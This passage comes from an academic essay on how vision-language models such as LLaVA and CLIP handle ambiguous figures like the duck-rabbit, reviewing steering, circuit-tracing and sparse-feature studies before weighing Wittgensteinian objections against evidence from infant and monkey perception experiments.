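Suppressing the writing features reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.7 percentage points, so the change was fairly specific. The experiment is good evidence that these features caused some of the wrong labels. It is less clear that they misrepresented anything, because the word "tiger" was in the picture. CLIP learnt from web captions, which sometimes repeat the words in a picture. Given that training, responding to the word may have been correct, and the label is wrong only for the task of naming the object.

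CLIP's score of 22.4% on the birds was far below chance for a choice between two answers, which suggests that it was relying on something misleading, presumably the background. But removing the background features hardly helped. Even when the researchers accepted some loss of accuracy on the other groups, the score rose only to 36.6%. Either the encoder also had information about the background in other features, or the background wasn't the main cause of the mistakes. An unsuccessful removal can't distinguish between these explanations, which is why Harding wants researchers to check several probes.

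Steering can also help larger encoders. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steered a larger version of CLIP and improved its accuracy on all three image datasets it tested, though by less than for a smaller version.

### Replacing Mars with Earth

In a VLM, researchers can also follow the effects of a change through the language model. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained networks called transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate one of the model's processing steps instead of rewriting its activations. They then computed how much each feature contributed to later ones and grouped the important features by hand into a *circuit*, a simplified diagram of how the model reached its answer.

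The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". In the middle layers, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the final output then related to Earth instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition predicts this result, which is better evidence than steering a feature like "say smile" because the researchers intervened on features linked to the picture, well before the output.

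Yang and colleagues also traced why the model miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand. It has features for counting visible things, but strong "hand" features activated the circuit for "five", and the features for "six" stayed weak. If this explanation is right, suppressing the "hand" features should make the model more likely to answer "six". The model may have had information about the sixth finger that did not affect its answer.

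The study covers one model, and its circuits depend on human judgement, with little quantitative evaluation. The researchers also ran the interventions on a copy of the model in which transcoders replaced some of the original parts, which they only approximate.

### A frog, a worm and a teapot

Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls the snap at prey. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". Both descriptions fit the same causes and effects. In a frog's normal surroundings, food and small moving objects nearly always go together, so stimulating the region and watching the frog snap doesn't help to choose between the descriptions.

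Inserting a "duck" state into a model and getting the answer "duck" has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether the state means "duck", "duck or decoy" or "thing with a flat bill". Follow-up questions, such as whether the thing in the picture could lay eggs, can narrow this down if these meanings would lead to different answers. But a language model can answer that question from the word "duck" alone, so the answer doesn't show that the intervention changed how the model processed the picture.

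Baker and colleagues also distinguish two ways a frog might be made to snap. A stroke might happen to cause the movement, or stimulating just the right neurons might make the frog hallucinate a worm. Only in the second case would the frog snap because of what the activity represents. Similarly, a large change to a feature's activity might make a model produce the word "duck" without making it treat anything in the picture as a duck.

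To help tell these cases apart, a researcher could insert the "duck" state while a VLM processes a picture of a teapot, then ask the model to mark the bill. If it marks a random place, the intervention has probably produced little more than the word "duck". If it marks the spout, and still does so when the teapot faces the other way, the inserted state must be working together with the shapes in the picture. The researcher should also ask for the bill without inserting anything, in case the model marks the spout simply because it was asked for a bill.

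## Ambiguous figures: behaviour and internal activity on the same images

A bistable figure such as the duck-rabbit has two incompatible readings, which people usually see one at a time. With an ordinary picture, such as one of a teapot, the researcher has to introduce the second reading. A bistable figure also has no single correct label that a model could reach by a shortcut. If a model calls the same duck-rabbit picture a duck after one question and a rabbit after another, the change must come from the question, the random choice of words, or something the model did with the picture. A researcher can examine the model's activations on the same trials to find out which.

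### The first benchmark

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 of these figures. They included versions of the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube (an outline cube that people see either from above or from below) and the Rubin vase (a vase whose sides form two facing profiles). They tested twelve models, partly by comparing the probabilities of two candidate labels. Most models clearly preferred one reading. Changing the brightness or adding a coloured tint usually made little difference. Rotating the picture had more effect, and so did rewording the prompt in some models.

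Most models still had similar preferences when the strongest tints turned the whole picture into a single colour. If a model prefers "duck" to "rabbit" even on a plain blue square, its preference on the drawing may have little to do with the drawing. The choice of language model also affected preferences, since two kinds of BLIP-2 model trained on the same captioned pictures, but containing different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some figures.

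The models' preferences didn't match people's well. Only three people took part in the main comparison, but Panagopoulou and colleagues also used eight versions of the Rubin vase that an earlier study had shown to 70 people. People favoured the faces when the two profiles differed, and the vase when the faces formed a continuous background. The models favoured the faces whether the profiles differed or were alike. They never favoured the vase in the versions where people did.

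### Famous figures and new ones

Another drawback of famous figures is that a model's training data may include explanations of them. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made non-illusory versions of ten well-known illusions, such as an ordinary duck for the duck-rabbit. The leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt described the picture as a visual illusion.

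The question about the duck was "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" This wording may have triggered associations with the famous figure, so the picture may not be the only cause of the models' errors. Newer models may also do better. But a model's answer that a drawing can be a duck or a rabbit may only repeat what people have written about a similar drawing.

None of the models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked to describe it. The models could still have learnt to associate the drawing with one of the two words, so the researchers also used their 50 generated duck-rabbits. They made these with a method called Visual Anagrams, in which an image generator produces one picture that should look like a drawing of a duck's head when upright and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. The interesting angles are in between,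 where neither animal is clearly easier to see. However, the researchers checked the figures with another VLM, not with people, and only at the two angles where one animal should be clear. At the angles in between, people might see two good readings or only a poor drawing of each animal.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, blended the animals in a different way. They took CLIP's vectors for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" and gave an image generator the mixture

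(1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit,

with α between 0.3 and 0.7. People and eight image classifiers then judged 300 of the resulting pictures. People were about equally likely to answer "duck" or "rabbit" when α was fairly close to 0.5. The classifiers reached that point at lower values, so they tended to favour the rabbit even when the mixture contained more duck.

This is a difference between people and the classifiers, but it doesn't show that the classifiers were wrong, because there is no reason to treat the midpoint between two of CLIP's vectors as the correct boundary. A blend also doesn't have to have two readings. For example, a mule is halfway between a horse and a donkey, but it doesn't look like a horse one moment and a donkey the next.

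### One animal at a time

The LLaVA models switch from duck to rabbit when the drawing turns slightly, and they also do this with the new figures. Takatsuki and colleagues tested five LLaVA models and four others. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 figures had a clear angle at which the more probable animal changed. Pictures of a separate duck and rabbit side by side showed no such reversal.

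The researchers also drew a small red circle at different places on the original duck-rabbit. A circle near the bill made words for the duck more probable, and one near the rabbit's mouth made words for the rabbit more probable. This roughly matches where people look when they see each animal. The pattern appeared in all five LLaVA models but was unclear in two of the other four. Earlier researchers had found that the LLaVA models' encoder is sensitive to red circles, so the result may not apply to VLMs in general.

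Verbal hints, unlike rotation and red circles, don't change the picture. The researchers asked for a list of the animals and then added a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the intended animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the generated figures. On pictures that showed only the other animal, the probability stayed between 0.03 and 0.05, so a hint needs some support from the picture to have much effect.

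But a hint can also affect the choice of word without affecting anything we would call seeing. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "d" made the model more likely to answer "deer", "dog" or "donkey", rather than "duck". The hint may have worked in much the same way on the ambiguous figures, where a word beginning with "d" did fit the picture. Telling the models that it was *not* Easter didn't reverse the effect of "Easter", which suggests that the word's associations mattered more than the sentence's meaning.

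The models seldom named both animals. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations of an answer, and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave these continuations about 10% of the total for the generated figures near their reversal angles, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side. Even when the researchers made the model begin with the animal it did not prefer ("I see a rabbit"), it was more likely to stop there than to add "and".

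People also report one animal at a time, but the models may resemble them only superficially. A model would presumably give only one name to a blurred photograph of something that might be a dog or a wolf, though people don't see such a photograph flip between the two. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency to settle on one interpretation isn't specific to bistable images. The prompt can also weaken this tendency. When they told the models that there were two animals, the two LLaVA-1.5 models gave 37% to 56% of the probability to answers naming more than one, although three of the non-LLaVA models hardly changed.

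The models' object counts are a better reason to take the resemblance seriously. When asked how many objects the picture contained, all five LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of about 0.9 or more for the duck-rabbits, and favoured "2" about as strongly for the side-by-side pictures. So they apparently treated the duck-rabbit as one thing that could be either animal, which is what seeing-as requires.

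The researchers then tried a figure where a raven and a bear occupy neighbouring areas, which makes them easier to see as two things.

| Model | Probability of answering "1" | Share of continuations naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

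Results from five models on one figure are weak evidence for a link between counting and naming, so the researchers also intervened by copying the vector of one patch at a time from a side-by-side picture into the model's run on an ambiguous figure. A few patches greatly raised both the probability of "2" relative to "1" and the probability of "and" relative to a full stop. This supports a causal link. But in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches strongly affected the probability of "and" without affecting the count, so counting can't fully explain the naming.

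### Following a hint through LLaVA

Takatsuki and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B to find out what the model took from each part of the duck-rabbit. Some patches gave "bird" and others "rabbit". When the researchers set the vectors of the patches for one animal to zero, the probability of that animal in the answer fell almost to zero. The language model therefore appears to receive and use evidence for both animals. Zeroing the same number of other patches would show how much of the drop came from losing part of the picture.

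Rotating the drawing or moving the red circle changed the balance between "bird" patches and "rabbit" patches, and the model's answer generally changed with it. The researchers expected verbal hints to work differently. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query. A hint like "It starts with 'r'" might change the queries so that the model picked up more of the evidence for a rabbit.

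To test this, the researchers ran the model once with a useful hint and once with "It starts with 'x'". They then replaced the queries that the first run had used on the picture with those from the second. This change accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect, so the hint did not work mainly by changing what the model picked up from the patches. Most of its effect passed through the text, from the hint to the position where the model produced its next word.

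This result counts against the idea that the hint made LLaVA see a rabbit. In LLaVA's usual format, the picture comes before the question, and each position can use information only from earlier ones, so the question cannot alter the patch vectors. A hint could therefore change what the model took from the picture mainly by changing the queries, and changing them had little effect. The model seems to have combined much the same visual information with a new reason to choose one of the words. A request to find the rabbit's mouth might depend much more on the queries, because the model would need information about a particular place in the picture.

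### Looking again

When people keep looking at the duck-rabbit, what they see often switches spontaneously between a duck and a rabbit. Takatsuki and colleagues stress that nothing in their experiments corresponds to this switching. The models encode the picture only once, so if a model changes its answer when asked to look again, the researchers would describe this as re-evaluating the same visual information rather than as a human-like switch.

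A closer comparison would need a model that collects new visual evidence as it works, such as DeepEyes, which can zoom in on parts of a picture. Each enlarged part is a new input, so what the model receives is no longer fixed, but people's view of a drawing also changes as they move their eyes. A researcher could let such a model examine the duck-rabbit without a time limit and check whether its reading changed before or after it moved to a different part.

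Another possible test is to show the model the duck-rabbit at a series of angles, rotating the figure clockwise in one conversation and anticlockwise in another. If the model kept its first reading longer than expected in both directions, that reading would depend on the earlier pictures as well as the current one.

Two identical duck-rabbits in one picture would be harder still. Many people can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, but the phrase "duck eats rabbit" can help. One could show a model the same picture and ask, "What tries to eat what?" To answer coherently, the model would have to treat two identical drawings differently. It could then mark each animal's mouth.

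### Two groups of features

Agate investigated where LLaVA-1.6-7B settles on a reading. The study used 83 figures, including all 29 from the first benchmark, and had the model write 40 captions for each in response to neutral instructions such as "Describe this image". For 38 figures, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions favoured neither, such as "a wireframe drawing of a cube" for a Necker cube.

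Agate then asked the model a forced-choice question of the form "Is this an X or a Y?" about each of these ten figures. The model now chose a reading for all of them. On seven figures it gave one of the answers at least 70% of the time, and on the other three, all Necker cubes, it gave each answer about half the time.

Agate used the SAE to find 15 features in the encoder for each reading of each kind of figure. The duck features, for instance, were more active on clear pictures of ducks than on clear pictures of rabbits. Both groups of features counted as active for 50 of the 69 figures that Agate analysed this way, including all 12 duck-rabbits. Agate concludes that the encoder represents both readings and that the model commits to one only later.

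### How many plain rabbits would pass?

This conclusion depends on what counts as active. Agate set the threshold for the duck features at their median activity on clear pictures of rabbits, and the threshold for the rabbit features at their median activity on clear pictures of ducks. The paper describes this as the level that pictures of the opposite kind can produce by chance, but about half of those pictures exceed it, because it is a median.

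The threshold for the duck features is their median activity on the 27 clear pictures of rabbits, so 13 of those pictures are above it (unless some are tied). Nearly all of these 13 should also pass the threshold for the rabbit features, which Agate chose because they respond to rabbits. About 13 of the 27 clear rabbits would therefore count as showing both animals. By the same reasoning, so would about 13 of the 26 clear ducks.

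The baseline for 50 out of 69 (72%) is therefore about 50%. The last column below shows how likely at least the observed number of passes would be if each figure had a 50% chance of passing.

| Kind of figure | Both groups active | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 0.02% |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 0.09% |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 | 3.5% |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 15% |
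| Face or vase | 7 of 16 | 77% |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 94% |

The results for the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube are well above this baseline, but those for the last three kinds of figure are no evidence that the encoder represents both readings. Even the small percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the figures within a group are often versions of the same drawing, and if one version passes, the others probably will too.

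The true baseline may also be higher than 50%. Agate set the thresholds using the same clear pictures used to choose the features. Features chosen for their low activity on certain pictures of rabbits will probably be a little more active on new ones. The clear pictures also showed ducks and rabbits in settings such as ponds and fields, whereas the duck-rabbit is usually a line drawing. Line drawings might activate both groups of features whether or not they are ambiguous.

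A researcher could easily make the missing comparison by putting line drawings of an ordinary duck, an ordinary rabbit and a teapot through the same procedure. If the teapot passed both thresholds, the duck-rabbit's result would mean very little. If hardly any of the plain drawings passed, Agate's claim would be much stronger. Raising the threshold to a level that only 5% of the opposite pictures exceed would also help. The paper leaves two other checks to later work, one with randomly chosen features and one with the labels of the two readings shuffled.

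### Steering towards the other reading

Agate also tried to change the captions by adding the average direction of the 15 features for one reading to the encoder's patch vectors. The study collected one caption per figure at each of six strengths. Without steering, 11 of the 12 captions for duck-rabbits named a duck. At the highest strength, four of the 12 named a rabbit.

Two of 12 captions named a rabbit at the lowest strength, compared with four of 12 at a strength 32 times greater. If strength made no difference, at least four of these six rabbit captions would come from the higher strength about a third of the time by chance. Steering may well have worked, but this experiment is too small to show it, and it doesn't include a random direction of the same size for comparison.

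For pictures with a face hidden in the scenery, steering towards the face raised the number of captions that mentioned it from three to six out of ten. Steering towards the scenery never raised the number that mentioned the scenery above five out of ten, the same as without steering.

None of the captions for the seven figures that show either a young or an old woman mentioned either reading, at any strength or in either direction. The captions did change in other ways, such as by mentioning exaggerated eyelashes or a hair ornament like a feather. Agate takes this as a sign that the added information reached the language model, even though its captions still gave neither reading.

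But the model was only captioning the pictures, and "a woman" is an accurate description of a young woman. Asking the model whether the woman was young or old while steering it would have been more informative. Agate also selected features for telling pictures apart, not for their effect on captions, so they may have been poor for steering, as most of CLIP's features were in the tests by Joseph and colleagues.

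The paper also classifies the young-or-old-woman drawings inconsistently. The abstract and the steering section call them "force-balanced", meaning that the model splits about evenly when it has to choose, but the behavioural results list four of them among the seven figures on which one answer clearly dominated. By those results, the only evenly split figures were the three Necker cubes, which Agate never steered. The paper therefore has no data to support its claim that steering can't settle evenly balanced figures.

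### Does a forced choice reveal a reading or create one?

Agate argues that the ten figures on which the model at first avoided choosing show that it had information about the readings all along. But a person who has to say whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails will also give an answer, though she has no information about the coin. An even split on the Necker cubes is what guessing would produce. Even a preference of 70% or more could come from the order of the options or from one word being more common.

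Takatsuki and colleagues have better evidence that a forced answer can depend on the picture. They asked nine models "Is it a bird or a rabbit?" and then repeated the question with the options reversed. Every model's answer still changed as the figure turned, whichever option came first, and generally near the same angle as before. The order of the options also affected some models. The researchers didn't use this question to test whether models report one reading at a time, because its wording assumes there is only one.

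Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four vision-language models pictures of people at work whose faces and other signs of gender were hidden. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, all four mostly answered "male", even for several jobs that mostly women do. For hairdressers, they answered "male" 88% to 97% of the time.

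The researchers compared the activations for each image patch with the model's vectors for words like "woman" and "father". For some jobs, including hairdresser and florist, the activations in the middle layers were closer to the female words, although the answer was usually "male". Removing a direction associated with gender from the middle layers of one model, Qwen2-VL, reduced its share of "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a direction taken from pictures of women changed some "male" answers to "female", but adding a random direction of the same size did not.

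The forced answers therefore drew on information that the model's neutral descriptions had not shown. But for several jobs they went against that information, so something else must have contributed, such as a general tendency to answer "male". This makes a forced answer an unreliable guide to what the activations favour. The results don't show what happens with the young-or-old-woman figure, because Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied missing information, not pictures that can be fully read in two ways.

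The simplest control for Agate's experiment would be to offer the model two readings that the figure doesn't support. If the model has to say whether the Necker cube is a teapot or a bicycle, and picks one just as readily, then its choice between "above" and "below" shows only that it picks one of the options it is given.

Someone who has only noticed the duck in the duck-rabbit figure may see the rabbit for the first time because a friend asks about it. That person isn't guessing, so it wouldn't count against a model if a question created its reading, provided that more changed than the word it answered with. In the drawing of the young or old woman, the same mark is the young woman's ear and the old woman's eye. A model should call that mark an ear after answering "young" and an eye after answering "old". The test would need newly generated figures.

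### Which part of the model settles the reading?

Takatsuki et al. and Agate both find signs that the encoder passes on evidence for both animals in the duck-rabbit, and that the language model turns this evidence into one name. The studies aren't fully independent, because both looked inside small LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024 that use the same kind of CLIP encoder. These models are also far less capable than the best current systems.

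They differ on how much the encoder contributes. Agate places the bottleneck after the encoder because both groups of features are active in the encoder. But one group can still be stronger than the other. If a drawing produces many duck patches and only a few rabbit patches, the language model's answer may just match the majority. The results with rotation and red circles suggest that it often does. In that case, much of the preference for one reading already comes from the encoder.

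Agate's forced-choice results can't rule out that LLaVA's encoder represents only a duck. The encoder never receives the question, so any effect of the question would have to arise later, whatever the encoder represents.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to suspect the encoder's output: overconfident visual vectors can make a VLM give nearly the same answer every time, even when the picture is ambiguous. A model that produces the caption "duck" forty times may therefore still be close to answering "rabbit". Huy and colleagues instead alter the picture slightly, keep the question the same and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies. This is a better way to find an ambiguity, but the picture is no longer fixed when the answer changes.

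In LLaVA, the encoder most plausibly determines much of how strongly the picture supports each reading, and the language model outputs a word based on that support, the question and its own biases. It is less clear that any part of the model selects a reading rather than just a word.

Some evidence from other VLMs also points to the language model. AmbiBench, a collection of 2,238 ambiguous images by Ma and colleagues (2026), supplied most of the figures that Agate added to the first benchmark. According to Agate, Ma and colleagues also identified attention heads that they call "perceptual-switch heads". Amplifying these heads raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3-2B, from 29% to 42%. This suggests that particular components help a model deal with ambiguous pictures, but higher accuracy over a whole collection doesn't show that the heads switch the model from one reading to another.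 To test that, a researcher would have to amplify and weaken the heads on a single figure, keeping the question the same, and check whether the model's answers about the figure's parts changed along with the name it gave the figure.

The division of labour may also depend on the model's design. InstructBLIP uses the question when it extracts information from the picture for the language model. Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest this is why the BLIP models reacted more to changes of wording than LLaVA did. A hint about rabbits could therefore change what the language model receives from the same drawing, which can't happen in LLaVA. Comparing the vectors extracted after "It's Easter" with those extracted after an irrelevant hint would show whether this happens in InstructBLIP.

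## Whether the evidence suffices without a language game

Suppose a VLM passed all these tests on unpublished figures: it called the same mark an ear after answering "young" and an eye after answering "old", it completed a duck-rabbit as either animal, and changing one internal state changed all these answers together. A follower of Wittgenstein could accept every result and still deny that the model sees a duck, because the model takes no part in the activities that give "duck" its meaning. If this objection is sound, better experiments of the same kind couldn't show that the model sees a duck. Tilghman's *Seeing and seeing-AS* (1988) drew AI researchers' attention to Wittgenstein's remarks on aspects, which tie the concept of seeing to language and human relations.

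### Being right and seeming right

The argument starts from the possibility of mistakes. Someone who sees the duck-rabbit as a duck isn't mistaken, but she can see it that way only if she can tell ducks from other things, and she could get that wrong. If nothing would count as her wrongly taking something for a duck, she wouldn't be taking anything for a duck. This raises the question of what makes one way of applying "duck" right and another wrong.

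Past examples alone can't settle whether a new use of a word is correct. Suppose a pupil has heard the word "duck" applied to fifty ducks and then applies it to a goose. His fifty examples also fit the rule "call every flat-billed water bird a duck", and by that rule he is right. Wittgenstein points out that if we can interpret a rule so that any action fits it, we can also interpret it so that the action breaks it, and then nothing would be right or wrong. He answers that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show their grasp in what they call following the rule or going against it. Following a rule is therefore a practice, like playing chess or making a report, and a person who thinks he is following a rule may not be.

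In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a man writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which he can't define or show to anyone. If he wonders whether today's sensation is really S, he has only his impression to go by, so whatever seems right to him is right. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* sets this out in three steps. Any language must allow a difference between being right and seeming right, a private language can't, and so there can't be a private language. Comparing one memory with another doesn't help if nothing independent can test either, which Wittgenstein likens to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. An experimenter who checks a model's answer of "duck" by asking the same model again does something similar.

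On this view, when a classifier labels a goose "duck", the label is wrong only by the standard of the people who use that label. The classifier hasn't broken any rule of its own, because it multiplies and adds the numbers exactly as it does for a duck.

But the diary argument applies only to a language that nobody else *could* understand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains. A secret code that others might decipher doesn't count. Anyone who has a network's weights can inspect its activations, so they aren't private in that sense. Excluding the network requires the stronger "community view", on which a language must have an actual community of users. Saul Kripke read Wittgenstein this way, but philosophers have argued about that reading since 1954. On the weaker reading, a castaway who had grown up alone could follow a rule as long as other people could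 in principle learn it and catch his mistakes.

### Pointing at a rabbit

Quine's linguist, who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and cannot be sure what the word means, has a related problem. Räz applies the example to researchers who try to name a network's features, and Demichelis applies it to the machine. During training, people in effect point to a picture and say "wolf", and nothing in the training shows whether they mean the animal, its ears or the snow. In another of Demichelis's examples, an image system asked for a dumbbell added a human arm, because an arm was holding the dumbbell in all the training photographs.

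Demichelis thinks other kinds of training are also ways of pointing. Engineers who reward some answers, or arrange data so that a network will find useful groups, are still showing the network what they mean. Since there is no further rule for applying the rules of a language, Demichelis concludes that it makes no sense to look for the rule by which a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog.

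This conclusion goes too far. Experiments can't produce a complete rule for "wolf", but they can show that a particular network's label depends on the snow, which is often what its users need to know. Quine's problem also applies to people, because a child who hears "rabbit" for the first time has no more evidence than the linguist.

But the child has some advantages. The encyclopedia mentions that most children learn to look at what an adult points to, whereas cats react to pointing almost at random. Wittgenstein calls the common behaviour of mankind the "system of reference" by which we interpret an unknown language. A child and a teacher both follow the running rabbit with their eyes, and neither tends to treat its left half as a separate thing. A classifier usually gets one label for a whole photograph, with nothing to direct it to the animal.

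Whether a model shares enough of our reactions is partly an empirical question. Wittgenstein says that communication requires people to agree in their judgements as well as their definitions, much as measuring depends on getting fairly constant results. So even if he is right, experiments on shared mistakes and metamers have some relevance. If a model groups a duck with a patch of noise, it's harder to claim that the model goes on from our examples as we do.

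### Monkeys at the levers

The opposing argument is that creatures without words already do what the objection says they can't. In 1993 Paul Quinn and colleagues showed photographs of cats to three- and four-month-old infants. The infants then looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, so they had apparently grouped the cats together. But after seeing a series of dogs, they showed no preference for a cat. Later experiments traced this difference to how varied the photographs were, which suggests that the infants were sorting by appearance. These results are evidence that infants can discriminate between cats and dogs, and perhaps classify them, but not that they can see one thing in two ways.

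Experiments on monkeys come closer. In binocular rivalry, a person's two eyes receive very different pictures, and she usually sees one for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. Leopold and Logothetis (1996), in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, trained two monkeys to press levers to report which way a striped pattern, or grating, was tilted. In training, both eyes received the same grating, so there was a right answer. The researchers rewarded every correct response until the monkeys were more than 95% accurate, and after that gave rewards only at the end of each viewing period. A wrong response ended the period immediately.

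They then mixed in stretches of 4 to 12 seconds during which the eyes received gratings at right angles to each other. For these stretches the researchers had no right answer to reward, since they couldn't tell which grating a monkey saw. They therefore checked in three other ways that the monkeys weren't pressing levers at random:

- In catch trials, they gradually replaced one eye's grating after a lever press, so that both eyes received the same one. If it matched the monkey's last report, the monkey should do nothing, and if it was the other grating, the monkey should respond at once. The monkeys did this correctly more than 95% of the time. A monkey that just alternated between the levers would have failed.
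- They compared how long each grating stayed visible. The average was 2.3 seconds for one of the monkeys and 1.4 seconds for people, but averages depend on the size and contrast of the gratings. Relative to the average, the durations varied almost equally, with a standard deviation of 49% of the mean for the monkey and 48% for people.
- They raised the contrast of one eye's grating. This shortened the periods when that grating was invisible but had little effect on how long it stayed visible, in both monkeys and people.

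These checks make a strong case that the monkeys' lever responses matched what they saw. The researchers also recorded from single brain cells. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, the activity of 6 out of 33 cells changed with the monkeys' reports, compared with 26 out of 68 in the later area V4. Six of those 26 were most active when the grating they normally responded to was invisible. Someone who took high activity in these six cells as a sign that the monkey saw the grating would have got it backwards, and a researcher could misread a feature in a network in the same way.

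A tilted grating isn't much like a picture of a duck, but Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997), in *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, used pictures of objects. According to Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, the monkeys learnt to pull the left lever for a sunburst pattern, the right lever for anything else, including people, apes, butterflies and man-made objects, and neither lever for a blend of two pictures. During rivalry, about 90% of the cells recorded in the temporal lobe were active or quiet depending on what the monkey reported. But the monkeys pulled the right lever for both faces and butterflies, so pulling it shows only that the monkey saw something other than the sunburst.

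Rivalry also involves two pictures, whereas the duck-rabbit is one drawing. Leopold and Logothetis suggest that a common mechanism may cause the switching in both cases, since rivalry and the Necker cube switch with similar timing. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The evidence also covers only some animals. According to *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026), nobody knows whether rodents experience rivalry.

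### Who decided which lever was right?

A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that using the levers is a practice too. People decided what each lever meant and enforced those meanings for months. *Measuring subjective visual perception in the nonhuman primate* (2003) calls the monkeys' responses subjective reports, but for Wittgenstein, making a report is a custom, and the monkeys have been taught only a small part of ours.

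Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, studied two monkeys that had never learnt to report what they saw. They showed a face to one eye and an object, such as a taco, to the other. Each picture contained a small spot that jumped to one of four places every two seconds, and they inferred which picture a viewer saw from which spot the viewer's eyes followed. They first checked this method on six people who also pressed buttons to say what they saw, and the average agreement was 93%.

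Following a spot shows that changes in which picture a monkey sees don't depend on its learning a signal for them, such as using a lever. It doesn't show that the monkeys took the face to be a face.

Monkeys even seem to have something like a distinction between being right and seeming right. According to *Sensory population activity reveals confidence computations in the primate visual system* (Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, 2025), a monkey's decisions about what it sees are more likely to be correct when it reports more confidence in them. So the monkey has some information about how likely it is to be wrong, without using language.

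The theories of function that Landau and Keren describe explain how an animal can make an error without language, although the disjunction problem remains. If a state in a monkey's brain has the function of indicating faces and a coconut produces it, the monkey has made an error, even if no creature has a word for faces.

The best reply is that a mechanism's function only lets us say that it has failed, not that it has made a mistake. A stopped clock fails to indicate the time, but it doesn't mistake the time for noon. To make a mistake, a creature must be able to treat its first response as one it might have to give up, for example by looking again or hesitating before it acts. Monkeys can do this, so the reply is a stronger objection to saying that clocks make mistakes than to saying that monkeys do.

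I find it hard to resist the conclusion that seeing something in a particular way does not, in general, require language.

That doesn't yet help the case for a VLM, because monkeys resemble people in many ways that a VLM doesn't, such as moving about, wanting things and getting hurt. Wittgenstein says that we can say only of a living human being, and of "what resembles (behaves like)" one, that it sees or is blind. He doesn't say how close the resemblance has to be.

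### Pawns, signatures and stop signs

Whether a practice is needed also depends on what the viewer is supposed to see. Edges, faces and ducks existed before anyone talked about them. A piece of wood is a pawn only because people play chess, and if the pawn gets lost, a bottle cap can replace it. Wittgenstein asks why his right hand can't give his left hand money. One hand can pass over the coins and the other can write a receipt, but the usual consequences of a gift don't follow. A name that someone scribbles to test a pen isn't a signature, even if it looks identical to one on a contract. A stop sign in a warehouse doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

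A viewer can still pick out most of these things without taking part in the practice. A pigeon could presumably learn to peck at stop signs, and people who don't play chess can find the pawns by their shape. The bottle cap is a better test because its shape doesn't help. To see it as a pawn, a viewer has to connect it with what pawns can do, such as capturing diagonally. A VLM might manage this from its training text, and so might an anthropologist who had read about chess but never played. Pawns depend on somebody having the practice of chess, but the viewer may only need to know about it.

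With ducks, people's practice settles which birds the word covers, but whether the word is true of a particular bird depends on the bird. Wittgenstein similarly denies that human agreement decides what is true. People agree in the language they use, and what they say in it is true or false. A monkey could therefore be right or wrong about whether a bird is in front of it, although it couldn't be right or wrong about the English word "duck".

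### A classifier, an encoder and a VLM

Suppose a wildlife survey uses a classifier to count ducks. When it labels a goose "duck", the survey's staff can discard the label or retrain the network, but the network can't defend the label or take it back. On a functional theory, its training gives it a standard for correct labels that doesn't depend on the staff. A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that the standard still came from a practice, since people labelled the training pictures. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the network itself has to take part in the practice or only needs to have been trained by people who did.

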